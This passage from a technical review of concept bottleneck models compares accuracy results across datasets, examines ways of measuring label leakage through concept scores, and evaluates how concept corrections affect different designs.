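| Black-box baseline | 92.7 ± 0.0 | 92.7 ± 0.0 | 74.9 ± 0.0 | 78.5 ± 0.3 |
| True-concept baseline | 60.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.5 |
| CBM | 91.2 ± 0.4 | 92.0 ± 0.2 | 73.8 ± 0.3 | 79.3 ± 0.4 |
| CBM with side-channel | 91.0 ± 0.2 | 92.2 ± 0.1 | 74.4 ± 0.1 | 79.6 ± 0.2 |
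| ACBM (autoregressive) | 52.3 ± 5.2 | 90.7 ± 0.1 | 67.0 ± 0.4 | 81.4 ± 0.5 |
| SCBM (stochastic) | 57.7 ± 0.6 | 90.8 ± 0.2 | 70.6 ± 0.2 | 76.6 ± 0.5 |
| CREAM without side-channel | 57.1 ± 0.1 | 92.3 ± 0.2 | 71.1 ± 0.2 | 80.7 ± 1.1 |
| CREAM | 92.4 ± 0.2 | 92.4 ± 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.3 | 80.9 ± 0.6 |
| CGM, learned graph | 68.8 ± 14.7 | 67.9 ± 7.4 | – | 81.7 ± 0.8 |
| CGM, given graph | 90.7 ± 0.2 | 90.3 ± 0.2 | – | 81.5 ± 1.4 |
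| C²BM | 92.0 ± 0.2 | 92.0 ± 0.2 | – | 76.2 ± 1.2 |

Concept accuracy for the same models was:

| Model | FashionMNIST, 8 concepts | FashionMNIST, 11 concepts | CUB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 96.7 ± 0.4 | 97.3 ± 0.1 | 80.9 ± 0.1 | 79.8 ± 0.2 |
| CBM with side-channel | 96.1 ± 0.2 | 97.4 ± 0.1 | 82.8 ± 0.1 | 80.0 ± 0.2 |
| ACBM | 98.9 ± 0.0 | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 94.2 ± 0.0 | 80.6 ± 0.5 |
| SCBM | 98.9 ± 0.0 | 97.5 ± 0.1 | 90.3 ± 0.0 | 80.5 ± 0.1 |
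| CREAM without side-channel | 99.1 ± 0.0 | 97.5 ± 0.3 | 85.7 ± 0.1 | 78.5 ± 1.5 |
| CREAM | 99.1 ± 0.0 | 98.1 ± 0.1 | 86.8 ± 0.0 | 79.9 ± 0.2 |
| CGM, learned graph | 90.1 ± 5.3 | 90.5 ± 1.2 | – | 82.2 ± 0.4 |
| CGM, given graph | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 97.7 ± 0.1 | – | 82.0 ± 0.1 |
| C²BM | 99.0 ± 0.0 | 98.1 ± 0.0 | – | 78.9 ± 0.6 |

The CUB results have gaps because the CGM was too slow for the dataset's large graph and the C²BM cannot accept the two-way links the researchers drew between attributes. They also tried the energy-based ECBM but could not get it to work well.

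The ranking changes considerably between datasets. On CUB, the autoregressive model has the best concept accuracy but the worst task accuracy, almost 7 points below the plain CBM. On CelebA, it beats the plain CBM on both measures. The C²BM ranks second on the incomplete FashionMNIST and last on CelebA.

Kalampalikis and colleagues write that their own design, CREAM, outperforms black-box models, but in their results it does so only on CelebA. It is 0.3 points behind on both versions of FashionMNIST and 2 points behind on CUB. They also write that adding a side-channel consistently improves both accuracies, but it slightly lowered both for the CBM on the incomplete FashionMNIST. The comparison also favors CREAM, because they tuned it for each dataset and ran the rival designs with their published settings.

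CREAM's accuracy on CelebA hardly depended on which graph it used. It scored 80.9% with the hand-drawn graph and 79.6% ± 2.2 with one that a CGM had learned, a difference too small to distinguish with five runs. Good accuracy is therefore no evidence that the links in the graph are right.

The plain CBM's 80.9% concept accuracy on CUB is a weak result. If a bird has at most one attribute from each of the 27 groups of mutually exclusive options, at least 85 of the 112 attributes are absent, so a model that always answered "absent" would score at least 76%. The plain CBM gets about 21 attributes wrong per bird, compared with 3.5 for the joint CBM of 2020. The frozen backbone cannot be the main cause of these errors, because the autoregressive model got fewer than 7 attributes wrong per bird with the same features.

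### Recent results for the CEM

Kalampalikis and colleagues did not include the CEM or the DCR. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (Fenoglio, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) includes the CEM in its comparison. The paper studies how institutions can train a model together without sharing their data, and it also reports each design trained on pooled data as a reference point. Five of its datasets come from Bayesian networks, known probability models in which each variable depends on a few others. One variable serves as the label and the rest as concepts. The other two datasets contain chest x-rays. An image-text model produced the concept labels for SIIM-Pneumothorax, and the CheXpert labels come from radiologists' reports.

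Task accuracy in percent, with the standard error over five runs, was:

| Dataset | Black box | CBM | CEM | CGM | C²BM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 80.7 ± 1.0 | 80.0 ± 1.0 | 80.4 ± 1.1 | 79.8 ± 1.2 | 80.3 ± 1.0 |
| Sachs | 77.7 ± 1.0 | 77.3 ± 0.9 | 77.3 ± 0.8 | 76.2 ± 1.2 | 77.9 ± 1.0 |
| Alarm | 74.0 ± 0.3 | 73.9 ± 0.5 | 71.6 ± 0.4 | 71.5 ± 0.9 | 72.8 ± 0.5 |
| Insurance | 76.3 ± 1.1 | 76.3 ± 1.4 | 76.0 ± 1.2 | 73.4 ± 1.1 | 74.8 ± 0.9 |
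| Hailfinder | 73.0 ± 0.8 | 74.2 ± 0.7 | 73.3 ± 0.6 | 72.2 ± 0.8 | 73.5 ± 0.6 |
| SIIM-Pneumothorax | 74.1 ± 0.6 | 73.9 ± 0.3 | 73.1 ± 0.7 | 68.8 ± 0.8 | 72.8 ± 0.1 |
| CheXpert | 72.0 ± 0.3 | 70.7 ± 0.5 | 66.6 ± 0.7 | 71.6 ± 0.3 | 69.4 ± 0.7 |

The CEM no longer shows the advantage it had in 2022. It never clearly beats the plain CBM, and it is clearly behind on Alarm and CheXpert, by 2.3 and 4.1 points. This makes sense for the Bayesian networks, because their concepts include every variable that directly influences the label, which leaves the CEM's vectors little to add. The CheXpert result is harder to explain, since its 14 findings were not designed to be a complete description. The CGM is last on six of the seven datasets and the best concept-based model on the seventh, although it was at the top of the table on CelebA.

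Fenoglio and colleagues also did not include the DCR, so neither comparison shows how it performs against newer designs. Its 2023 figures cannot be used instead, because they come from different tasks and mostly use a different measure.

### Which differences are larger than the noise?

Modest accuracy gaps in the comparison by Kalampalikis and colleagues may be less decisive than they look. The standard deviations are small, often 0.2 or 0.3 points, but the models shared a frozen backbone, so repeated runs varied only the layers on top of it. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained whole networks, the 95% interval for the soft CBM on CUB was 6 points wide. The choice of test images also adds uncertainty. An accuracy of 74% on 5,794 test photographs has a standard error of about 0.6 points, although testing every model on the same photographs makes comparisons somewhat more precise.

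On CUB, gaps of less than a point could be noise, including the 0.6 points between the CBM with a side-channel and the one without. The autoregressive model trails by almost 7 points, which is far too much to be noise. On CelebA, the two CGMs, the autoregressive model and both versions of CREAM are within about a point of each other, and five runs are too few to rank them. The stochastic CBM and the C²BM are clearly worse, by about 4 to 5 points. On the complete FashionMNIST, the top five concept-based models span 0.4 points, or about 40 of the 10,000 test images. On the incomplete version, the accuracy of the CGM with a learned graph varied so much that its average means little.

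Accuracy often differs more between papers than between designs. The jointly trained CBM identified 80.1% of birds in CUB in 2020, or 77.6% when its label predictor took probabilities as input. The equivalent model scored 73.0% in the CEM paper and 73.8% in the comparison by Kalampalikis and colleagues. Each paper used a different backbone and training procedure. A new design that reaches 78% on CUB could be 4 points ahead of the CBM or 2 points behind it, depending on which paper's CBM figure is used.

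### Does better task accuracy cost concept accuracy?

Six of the models that Kalampalikis and colleagues tested ran on all four datasets. Among these six, the models that predicted labels better tended to predict concepts worse on CUB, but the two accuracies were almost unrelated on the other three datasets. We ranked the models by task accuracy and by concept accuracy, then calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It is −0.89 on CUB and between −0.13 and 0.14 on the other datasets. Six models is a small sample, but these results don't fit a general trade-off between task and concept accuracy.

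Even on CUB, the reversal depends on the experiment. When Koh and colleagues varied the weight on the concepts in joint training, they found some tension between task and concept accuracy on CUB and almost none on the x-rays. But in the CEM paper, task accuracy on CUB differed by 10 points between designs while concept accuracy was nearly the same.

The trade-off on CUB probably comes from how each design passes on its mistakes. Missing concepts cannot explain it, because CUB's concept set is complete. The autoregressive model's label predictor receives only zeros and ones, and with six or seven of them wrong, one species can easily look like another. The plain CBM passes on graded scores, which its label predictor can learn to use even when they fall on the wrong side of the threshold. If this explanation is right, a backbone that detects attributes better should narrow the gap between the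 two.

Missing concepts matter much more on FashionMNIST. Adding the three season concepts raised the task accuracy of the autoregressive model, the stochastic CBM and CREAM without its side-channel by 33 to 38 points. No other model changed by more than about a point. Only these three stayed below the 60% ceiling on the incomplete version. The others had a side-channel, except the plain CBM, which leaked information through its concept scores.

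On the incomplete version, CREAM with its side-channel had the highest accuracy on both labels (92.4%) and concepts (99.1%), so high task accuracy did not require low concept accuracy. But all of its label accuracy above 60% came from outside the concepts, and neither accuracy measures how much a prediction depends on the concepts.

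## Does high accuracy show that a model relies on its concepts?

High accuracy does not show that a model relies on its concepts, and sometimes it is evidence that the model uses other information. On the version of FashionMNIST with eight concepts, the plain CBM labelled 91.2% of the pictures correctly, although the true concept values allow only 60%. The difference came from leakage, which means that the model's concept scores carried extra information about the label.

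A concept score may also fail to track the property it is named for. For example, a model may recognise a bird's species and infer "curved beak" from that, without using the beak itself. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that concept scores can misrepresent their concepts without leaking information, and that a label predictor can exploit leaked information even when the scores are faithful.

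### How extra information gets in

Parisini and colleagues illustrate leakage through scores with a task that has two concepts and the label "at least one of them is present". In a hard CBM, the scores for the first concept mostly cluster near 0 and 1, but in a jointly trained soft CBM they also shift depending on whether the second concept is present. This happens because joint training also adjusts the concept predictor to reduce label errors. A shift from 0.05 to 0.2, for example, can make the label easier to predict without changing the yes-or-no answer for the concept, so it adds little to the penalty for concept errors. When that penalty had a weight of only 0.01, the scores for the first concept looked more like the label than like the concept.

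Parisini and colleagues then varied the training conditions. Raising the weight on the concepts reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and training often failed at weights above about 10. Models that passed on logits kept more leakage than models that passed on probabilities. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 kinds of model, and giving a linear label predictor a rule it could not express increased it in 7 of 9. Researchers choose linear layers for CBMs to keep the label predictor readable, but if the rule is too complicated for a linear layer, joint training tends to move the missing part into the concept scores, where nobody can read it.

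The label predictor in a CEM reads vectors, so extra information can bypass the concept scores. Across the CEMs that Parisini and colleagues trained, task accuracy rose with the amount of label information in the vectors and was unrelated to concept accuracy. They also cite an earlier CUB experiment in which removing up to 90% of the concepts left a CEM's species accuracy essentially unchanged.

With stronger training on the concepts, the displayed probabilities carried less extra information, but each vector carried more information about the other concepts. Someone who inspected only the probabilities would have concluded that the CEM was leaking less. But part of the increase in the vectors may be harmless. The measure for vectors does not subtract the true correlations between concepts, so a vector that captures "mainly yellow" better will also predict "yellow crown" better.

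CEMs can also leak through RandInt, which replaces some predicted concepts with their true values during training. If a bird has a striped chest, a correction selects the vector for "present". Training can therefore put more information about the species into that vector than into the one for "absent". For birds with plain chests, the "absent" vector can hold more. A correction then improves the label by selecting the vector with more information about the species, even if the label predictor makes little use of the concept itself. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it on CUB and one artificial dataset, but not on three others.

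### Measuring leakage

Kalampalikis and colleagues define leakage as the surplus over the best accuracy that the true concepts allow:

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy with true concepts, 0).

For the plain CBM on eight-concept FashionMNIST, the surplus is 91.2 − 60 = 31.2 points. The surplus is easy to compute and gives strong evidence of leakage, but it can only detect leakage when the concept set is incomplete. On the 11-concept version, the true-concept baseline is 100%, so the surplus is zero however much a model leaks. The measure also does not apply to models with a side-channel.

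Kalampalikis and colleagues used the surplus to find out which parts of CREAM prevent leakage. The surplus was 30.3 points when they removed the side-channel and enforced only the links between concepts. Making the probabilities of mutually exclusive concepts add up to 1 cut it to 7.6, with wide variation between runs. Restricting which concepts may influence which classes removed it, probably because T-shirts, pullovers and shirts then all depend on the single score for "tops", and that score can carry little information about which of the three a picture shows.

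The LEAK score of Debole and colleagues can detect leakage even when the concept set is complete. It uses the fact that concepts only weakly related to the label should be poor at predicting it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Rank the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first.
2. For each ℓ from 1 to k, train one linear classifier to predict the label from the model's scores for the first ℓ concepts, and another to predict it from their true values.
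3. Subtract the F1 score obtained with true values from the F1 score obtained with the model's scores, and count negative gaps as zero.
4. Average the gaps, and divide by the average that a perfect classifier would have produced.

Suppose there are three concepts, and the F1 scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 with true values and 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 with the model's scores. The gaps are 0.4, 0.3 and 0, which average 0.23. A perfect classifier would have gaps of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.47, so LEAK is 0.5. Comparing only the complete sets would miss this leakage, because the gap is 0 with all three concepts. LEAK can still miss information that the scores encode nonlinearly, because the classifiers are linear.

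Parisini and colleagues measure the extra information directly. Their concepts-task leakage score, CTL, is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)),

averaged over all concepts. Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the label is worth 1 bit, the true concept provides 0.2 bits about it and the model's score provides 0.5, the leakage is 0.3. An interconcept score, ICL, makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts. Both are close to zero for hard CBMs, as they should be.

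To validate these scores, Parisini and colleagues replaced all predicted concepts with their true values and measured how far task accuracy fell below that of a label predictor trained on true concepts. Across eight tests, CTL's correlation with this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for the oracle impurity score. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes a more controlled check using artificial data, where the label depends on the concepts plus a leakage term of adjustable size.

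A low leakage score can also mean that the model barely uses its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues calculated both scores for one training run of four designs:

| Design | Extra information about the label (CTL) | Extra information about other concepts (ICL) |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based concept bottleneck model (ECBM) has the lowest leakage scores, but Skirzyński and colleagues attribute this to the model predicting the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Leakage scores are therefore hard to interpret without a measure of how much a model depends on its concepts.

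For models with a side-channel, Kalampalikis and colleagues propose concept channel importance (CCI). It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Let v be the reduction in prediction error when the label predictor receives the concepts, the side-channel or both. The value of the concepts is the average of what they add on their own and what they add to the side-channel:

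φ_concepts = ½ [v(concepts) + v(both) − v(side-channel)].

The formula for the side-channel is the same with the roles swapped, and CCI = φ_concepts / (φ_concepts + φ_side-channel). If the error falls by 1.0 with the concepts alone, 0.6 with the side-channel alone and 1.4 with both, then φ_concepts is 0.9, φ_side-channel is 0.5 and CCI is 0.64.

Kalampalikis and colleagues require a CCI above 0.5. Switching the side-channel off more often during training raised CCI, and models whose side-channel was almost never switched off fell below 0.5. But CCI counts everything that passes through the concept scores as reliance on concepts, including leaked information. A CBM without a side-channel therefore gets the maximum CCI of 1, even if its surplus is 31 points.

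### The audit of CUB

The surplus is uninformative on CUB with its usual labels, because the true-concept baseline there is 100%. Saralajew and colleagues therefore went back to the original annotations of each photograph and trained three kinds of classifier to predict the species from the same 112 attributes. The best, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of the birds, whereas CBMs and CEMs commonly exceed 70%.

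Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as a reference point rather than an upper limit. The crowdworkers' labels contain mistakes, and a network may detect degrees of colour or shape that a yes-or-no label cannot record.

The annotators' labels agree with the usual class-level labels about 82% of the time, and this rises to only 84% when counting just the labels they were surest of. A model that predicted exactly what the annotators saw would therefore have a concept accuracy of about 82% on the standard benchmark, but the CBM and CEM in the audit reached 95%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score so far above 82% only by predicting attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph.

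Some of the excess may be due to annotation errors rather than to models bypassing their concepts, because the species-wide vote also corrects careless annotations. When CBMs and CEMs were trained on the image-level labels, their predictions matched the class-level labels on 84% of pairs and the image-level labels on only 80%. Training had apparently averaged out some of the crowdworkers' mistakes. If so, error-free image-level labels would probably identify more than 37.5% of the birds.

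To find out whether the models use information that their scores do not show, Saralajew and colleagues froze each one and fitted linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the species from its concept scores. They did the same with rounded scores and, for the CEM, with its vectors. Species accuracy in percent was:

| Training labels | Model | The model itself | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors |
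|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level | CEM | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| Class-level | CBM | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – |
| Image-level | CEM | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 |
| Image-level | CBM | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – |

With class-level labels, the CEM's accuracy is 7.2 points higher than its concept scores can account for, and with image-level labels it is 15.3 points higher. Probes on its vectors come within 2 points of the model's accuracy, so the vectors contain the information missing from the scores.

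The CBM's smaller gaps must come from differences between the probe and the CBM's label predictor, because that predictor receives only the concept scores. This rules out the suggestion by Saralajew and colleagues that the gaps may partly reflect a path around the concepts. The gaps therefore help to show how large a gap the method can produce without any bypass. If the probe accounts for a similar part of the CEM's gap with class-level labels, bypassing the concepts may account for only 3 or 4 points. The CEM's gap with image-level labels is far too large for the probe to explain.

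With class-level labels, rounding the scores removes almost no information about the species, because the pattern of present and absent attributes still identifies it. When Saralajew and colleagues matched the CEM's rounded concepts to the species with the most similar attribute list, they found the right species for 70.5% of birds. A hard CBM can therefore have no leakage on CUB and still recognise the species first, then fill in its attributes.

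Next, they built variants of one model to find out how species information gets into the scores. Some used an ordinary network, ResNet-50, which can draw on the whole photograph for every concept. Others used BagNet, whose features each depend on one small square of the photograph. Each variant had either one layer shared by all concepts or a separate layer for each. A probe then measured how many species could be recovered from the concept scores:

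| What each feature can see | Layers | Trained on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy recovered from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | separate | concepts | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Whole photograph | shared | concepts | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| 33-pixel squares | separate | concepts | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 33-pixel squares | shared | concepts | 77.2% | 20.6% |
| 33-pixel squares | separate | concepts and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |
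| 17-pixel squares | separate | concepts | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9-pixel squares | separate | concepts | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Limiting features to 33-pixel squares cuts recoverable accuracy from 72% to 43%, close to the 37.5% reference. Saralajew and colleagues infer that most of the species information in ordinary concept scores comes from outside any one small patch. But the comparison can't fully separate the loss of shortcuts from the loss of evidence for the concepts. The 33-pixel model gets about 11 attributes wrong per bird instead of 5, and some attributes, such as overall shape, don't fit in a small square. With 9-pixel squares, concept accuracy is no better than a model could achieve by always answering "absent", so the drop in recoverable accuracy to 16% is weak evidence about shortcuts.

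The row with species training shows most clearly how label training changes the concept scores. The accuracy with which species can be recovered from the scores rises by 12 points, but concept accuracy falls by 20 points, to below the level for always answering "absent".

Saralajew and colleagues had also suspected that shared layers let in species information, but sharing layers lowered both accuracies. This may not apply to ordinary CBMs, because all the variants scored concepts by the direction of a feature vector and ignored its length, which makes it hard for one shared vector to match several concepts at once.

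They examined vector length separately, in a standard CBM with a species accuracy of only 39.8%. Almost all the variation in its raw scores came from the lengths of the feature and concept vectors rather than how well their directions matched. Removing the effect of length barely changed concept accuracy but cut species accuracy to 3.4%. They conclude that length carries species information, though removing its effect also made the range of scores much narrower, which may also have made the label harder to learn.

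The audit did not test every combination of these choices, and ResNet-50 and BagNet differ in more than how much of the photograph each feature covers. Saralajew and colleagues therefore present the results as evidence of where species information enters, not as exact shares. They studied only CUB, so leakage may be higher or lower on other datasets.

### Where in the image does a score come from?

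Because each BagNet feature depends on a known square, Saralajew and colleagues could trace every concept score in the 33-pixel model to the place that produced it. CUB also marks the positions of body parts. They counted a score as correctly located if its strongest response was within about 34 pixels of the right part, in images 224 pixels wide:

| Body part | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on image-level labels |
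|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model usually located body, wing and tail attributes outside those parts, most often on the head. These labels assign the same attributes to every bird of a species, and the head is the most distinctive part of many species, so recognising the head is enough to predict the colour of the tail. Image-level labels weakened this shortcut but did not remove it.

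A stricter test used pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a yellow belly and a yellow crown. The strongest response was closer to the correct part 52% of the time with class-level labels and 57% with image-level labels, compared with 50% for guessing. All these figures cover only attributes that the model correctly predicted as present.

The CEM has no comparable map of where its scores come from, so Saralajew and colleagues blurred the relevant body part and checked whether the score fell. In the 33-pixel model trained on class-level labels, scores fell by 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1, 0.36 more than when they blurred a random area. Blurring the head affected scores for head attributes much more than blurring other parts affected scores for those parts' attributes.

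Blurring the part lowered the CEM's scores, which range from 0 to 1, by only 0.03, compared with 0.01 for blurring a random area. Yet it changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so the species prediction depended on evidence that barely affected the displayed concept scores. The CEM may be more sensitive to the right part than these figures suggest, because a sizeable change in the logit can barely move a probability that is close to 1. However, a user sees only the probability, which would not explain the new species.

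*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) reports related tests on post-hoc CBMs. These models start from a network already trained to classify birds. For each concept, the method finds a direction in the network's features that separates images with the concept from images without it. It then trains a linear predictor to label images from their scores along these directions.

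Their concept existence metric (CEM, unrelated to concept embedding models) checks whether the concepts that contribute most to a prediction are present in the image. A concept's contribution is its score multiplied by its weight for the predicted species. The top concept was present in 49% of all test images and in 55% of those the model classified correctly. Ranking concepts by score alone raised the figure for all images to 84%, so the model often detected concepts that were present but based its prediction on others.

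This test is somewhat unfair, because the absence of a concept can be good evidence. For the American redstart, a bird with a black throat, the most important concept was "white throat". If both the score and the weight were negative, the model correctly used the lack of a white throat as evidence for a redstart, but the metric would still count this as a failure.

Their location metric is stronger evidence. It measures how often the image region that responds most strongly to a concept contains the centre of the correct body part. For the top concept, this happened 13% of the time when the region covered a twelfth of the image and 59% when it covered half. Randomly placed regions of those sizes would contain the centre about 8% and 50% of the time, so these models locate concepts only slightly better than chance.

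### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake when the concept set is incomplete, because an accurate model must then use information that the concepts don't provide. The proposed aim is instead "benign leakage", which requires a representation of each concept in which corrections change one part and leave the rest unchanged. The unchanged parts should contain the information about the label that the true concepts lack. The part that corrections change should contain whatever the concept itself reveals about the label.

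A representation like this is not enough if the label predictor ignores the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds a training penalty for label errors that remain when every concept has its true value:

L_int = L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

Here g(x | C := c) is the concept predictor's output after a full correction. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising this penalty makes the remainders as informative about the label as possible, provided that f is flexible enough and corrections already affect only the concept part. It is less certain that training will also put concept information in the concept part. That argument relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions, and its support is experimental. In one test, a network trained with the penalty was not explicitly trained to predict concepts, but the neurons that the corrections overwrote learned to predict them with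 an average AUC of 80.8%.

The hybrid that outperformed the strict 22-concept CBM on CUB had 500 extra numbers and was trained with this penalty. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model's label predictor. The hybrid and the strict CBM shared an average of 4.3 of the five. Two strict CBMs trained from different random starts shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without the penalty shared only 2.0 with the strict CBM. This is good evidence that the penalty makes the hybrid use concepts in much the same way as the strict CBM. It doesn't show that the hybrid relies mainly on concepts, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. Concept channel importance would be a more direct test.

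Parisini and colleagues are more cautious, especially about medicine. They describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. If training encodes signs of spread in the score for tumour grade, a doctor cannot see that information, and correcting the grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. They think a task is not suited to a concept-based model if the available concepts cannot predict the label well enough.

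The two positions are closer than they appear. Espinosa Zarlenga's definition would also rule out the biopsy model, because correcting the grade overwrites the leaked information. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) similarly argues that extra information about the label can be useful if it is well controlled, but that a concept's representation should never carry information about other concepts. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can help, and ask researchers to identify where the additional accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. The two sides still disagree about whether a partly explained prediction is good enough, which depends on what is at stake.

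CREAM and the plain CBM, which both scored above 91% on eight-concept FashionMNIST, illustrate the difference between controlled and uncontrolled leakage. CREAM's side-channel values stayed nearly constant for trousers and dresses, which the concepts are enough to identify, but varied widely for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots, which the concepts cannot identify. CREAM was thus using its side-channel mainly to supply information missing from the concepts. The plain CBM encoded the missing information in the scores for its named concepts. When Kalampalikis and colleagues replaced those scores with the true concept values, the model's accuracy fell to the 60% baseline.

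## How much does correcting concepts help each design?

Correcting concepts helps most when the concept list covers what determines the label and the label predictor was trained on true concept values. On a benchmark of fictional robots, a CBM that meets both conditions starts out less accurate than a black box but overtakes it after one correction per robot. If either condition fails, the same corrections may help little or even make the model worse.

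### Choices in the test

Most studies simulate a perfect corrector, but designs apply a correction differently. A CBM's label predictor receives the true value if it was trained on zeros and ones, or the 5th or 95th percentile from training if it takes raw scores, as in the bird models of Koh and colleagues. A CEM uses only its "present" or "absent" vector, which it still computes from the image. A ProbCBM substitutes a learned vector that is the same for every image. An ECBM, as Skirzyński and colleagues ran it, predicts the label from the image until someone makes a correction, and from the concepts afterwards. A correction can therefore discard useful information while fixing a mistake.

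The order of corrections matters too. For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues measured on validation data how much it helped to correct each finding alone, and then always started with the most useful one. For the birds, they chose groups of attributes at random. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared orders that adapt to each image. One starts with the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5. Another starts with the concept whose correction should change the label prediction most, as measured by

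s_i = (1 − ĉ_i) D(ŷ if c_i = 0, ŷ) + ĉ_i D(ŷ if c_i = 1, ŷ).

Here ĉ_i is the predicted probability of concept i, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new label probabilities are from the current ones.

In the banana example, the scores were 0.8 for "soft", 0.1 for "round" and 0.3 for "yellow". Both orders start with "yellow". The uncertainty order then moves to "soft", but correcting it doesn't change the predicted label because "soft" has no weight in the label predictor. The expected-change order moves to "round" instead. It runs the label predictor 2k + 2 times per image, or 226 times for 112 attributes, but this still takes little time compared with the time a person spends making corrections.

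On CUB, halving the species error took 43 attribute corrections in random order, but only 12 when correcting the most uncertain attributes first. When each correction covered a whole group of related attributes, it took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 with the most uncertain first. If two papers use different orders, the difference between their results is partly due to the order rather than the models.

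*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses one fixed concept order for the whole dataset, favouring concepts that are relevant to the label and don't repeat each other. This reduced the number of corrections needed by about a factor of ten compared with no ordering. The paper also reports that including uncorrected concepts can lower accuracy. With 16 CUB attributes corrected, a label predictor that read only those 16 was 88.7% accurate, while one that also read the 96 uncorrected scores was 83.0% accurate, probably because it had not learned to handle a mixture of exact values and uncertain scores.

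Skirzyński and colleagues correct an image only if correcting at least one set of concepts within the budget has more than a 20% chance of changing the predicted label. They calculate this chance for each set by assuming the model's own concept probabilities are right. For the banana, correcting "yellow" has a 30% chance of changing the label. In their results, "all concepts" means correcting every concept on the images that pass the 20% threshold and leaving the other images uncorrected.

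### Measuring the benefit

The simplest measure is a model's accuracy after corrections minus its accuracy before them. This can flatter a model that starts out badly. For decision support, where an expert works with the model, Skirzyński and colleagues therefore define gain as

gain = accuracy after corrections − accuracy of a black box.

A CBM that rises from 84% to 87% has improved by 3 points, but its gain over an 88% black box is −1.

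For automation, the model handles confident cases and defers the rest to a person. It defers a case when its probability for the label falls in a band around 0.5. Coverage is the share of cases it decides, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. Evaluators set a target for selective accuracy, such as 99%, and choose the band to meet it on validation data. The benefit is then

work saved = coverage − average share of concepts that a person checks.

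Suppose a model with 27 concepts decides 80 of 100 cases alone. A person checks three concepts in each of the other 20, which lets the model decide seven more. Coverage is then 87%, and the person has checked 20/100 × 3/27 = 2.2% of all the concepts. Work saved is the difference between the two, 84.8%.

### Results on photographs and x-rays

In the 2020 experiments, correcting two findings per knee x-ray reduced the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained CBM was slightly worse than the others before correction but the best once all ten findings were correct, which is consistent with its label predictor having learned from true values. Replacing the label predictor's small neural network with a linear layer made corrections less effective, even though accuracy before correction was similar. Koh and colleagues could not explain why corrections helped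 less.

Kalampalikis and colleagues corrected concepts in random order and found that the designs responded very differently. The plain CBM fell to 60% on the eight-concept FashionMNIST, and both it and the stochastic CBM got worse at some points on CUB. On CelebA, the C²BM barely changed until more than five of the seven concepts were correct. Also on CelebA, the CGMs finished above the true-concept baseline, so they must still have been using information from outside the concepts.

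CREAM's accuracy improved steadily with corrections. It peaked after six corrections on the eight-concept version of FashionMNIST and nine on the 11-concept version, because only those six or nine concepts feed directly into the label. Skipping the rest saves at most two corrections per image. Versions of CREAM that relied more on their concepts, as measured by concept channel importance, gained more from corrections.

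*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* also finds that correcting several concepts can increase a CBM's error, and attributes this to extra information in the concept scores. On AwA2, where all the models retained little extra information, corrections helped every design about equally.

### Robots with a known rule

On real photographs, it is hard to tell whether a correction failed because of the design, the concept list or the annotations. Skirzyński and colleagues separate these causes with their robot pictures. The two types are called Glorps and Drents, and the 7,680 possible robots differ in nine body parts. Their main labelling rule gives each robot a score:

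- 6 points each for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears;
- 8 points for pointy feet;
- −3 points for knees and −2 for elbows;
- −16.5 points for every robot, which makes the two types equally common.

A positive score almost always means a Glorp. For example, a robot with a closed mouth, a round body and a round head but none of the other scoring features gets 18 − 16.5 = 1.5 points, so it is a Glorp. Adding knees lowers the score to −1.5 and makes it a Drent. Knees can decide close cases despite their small weight, but the concept predictor detects them no better than chance in the 32-pixel images.

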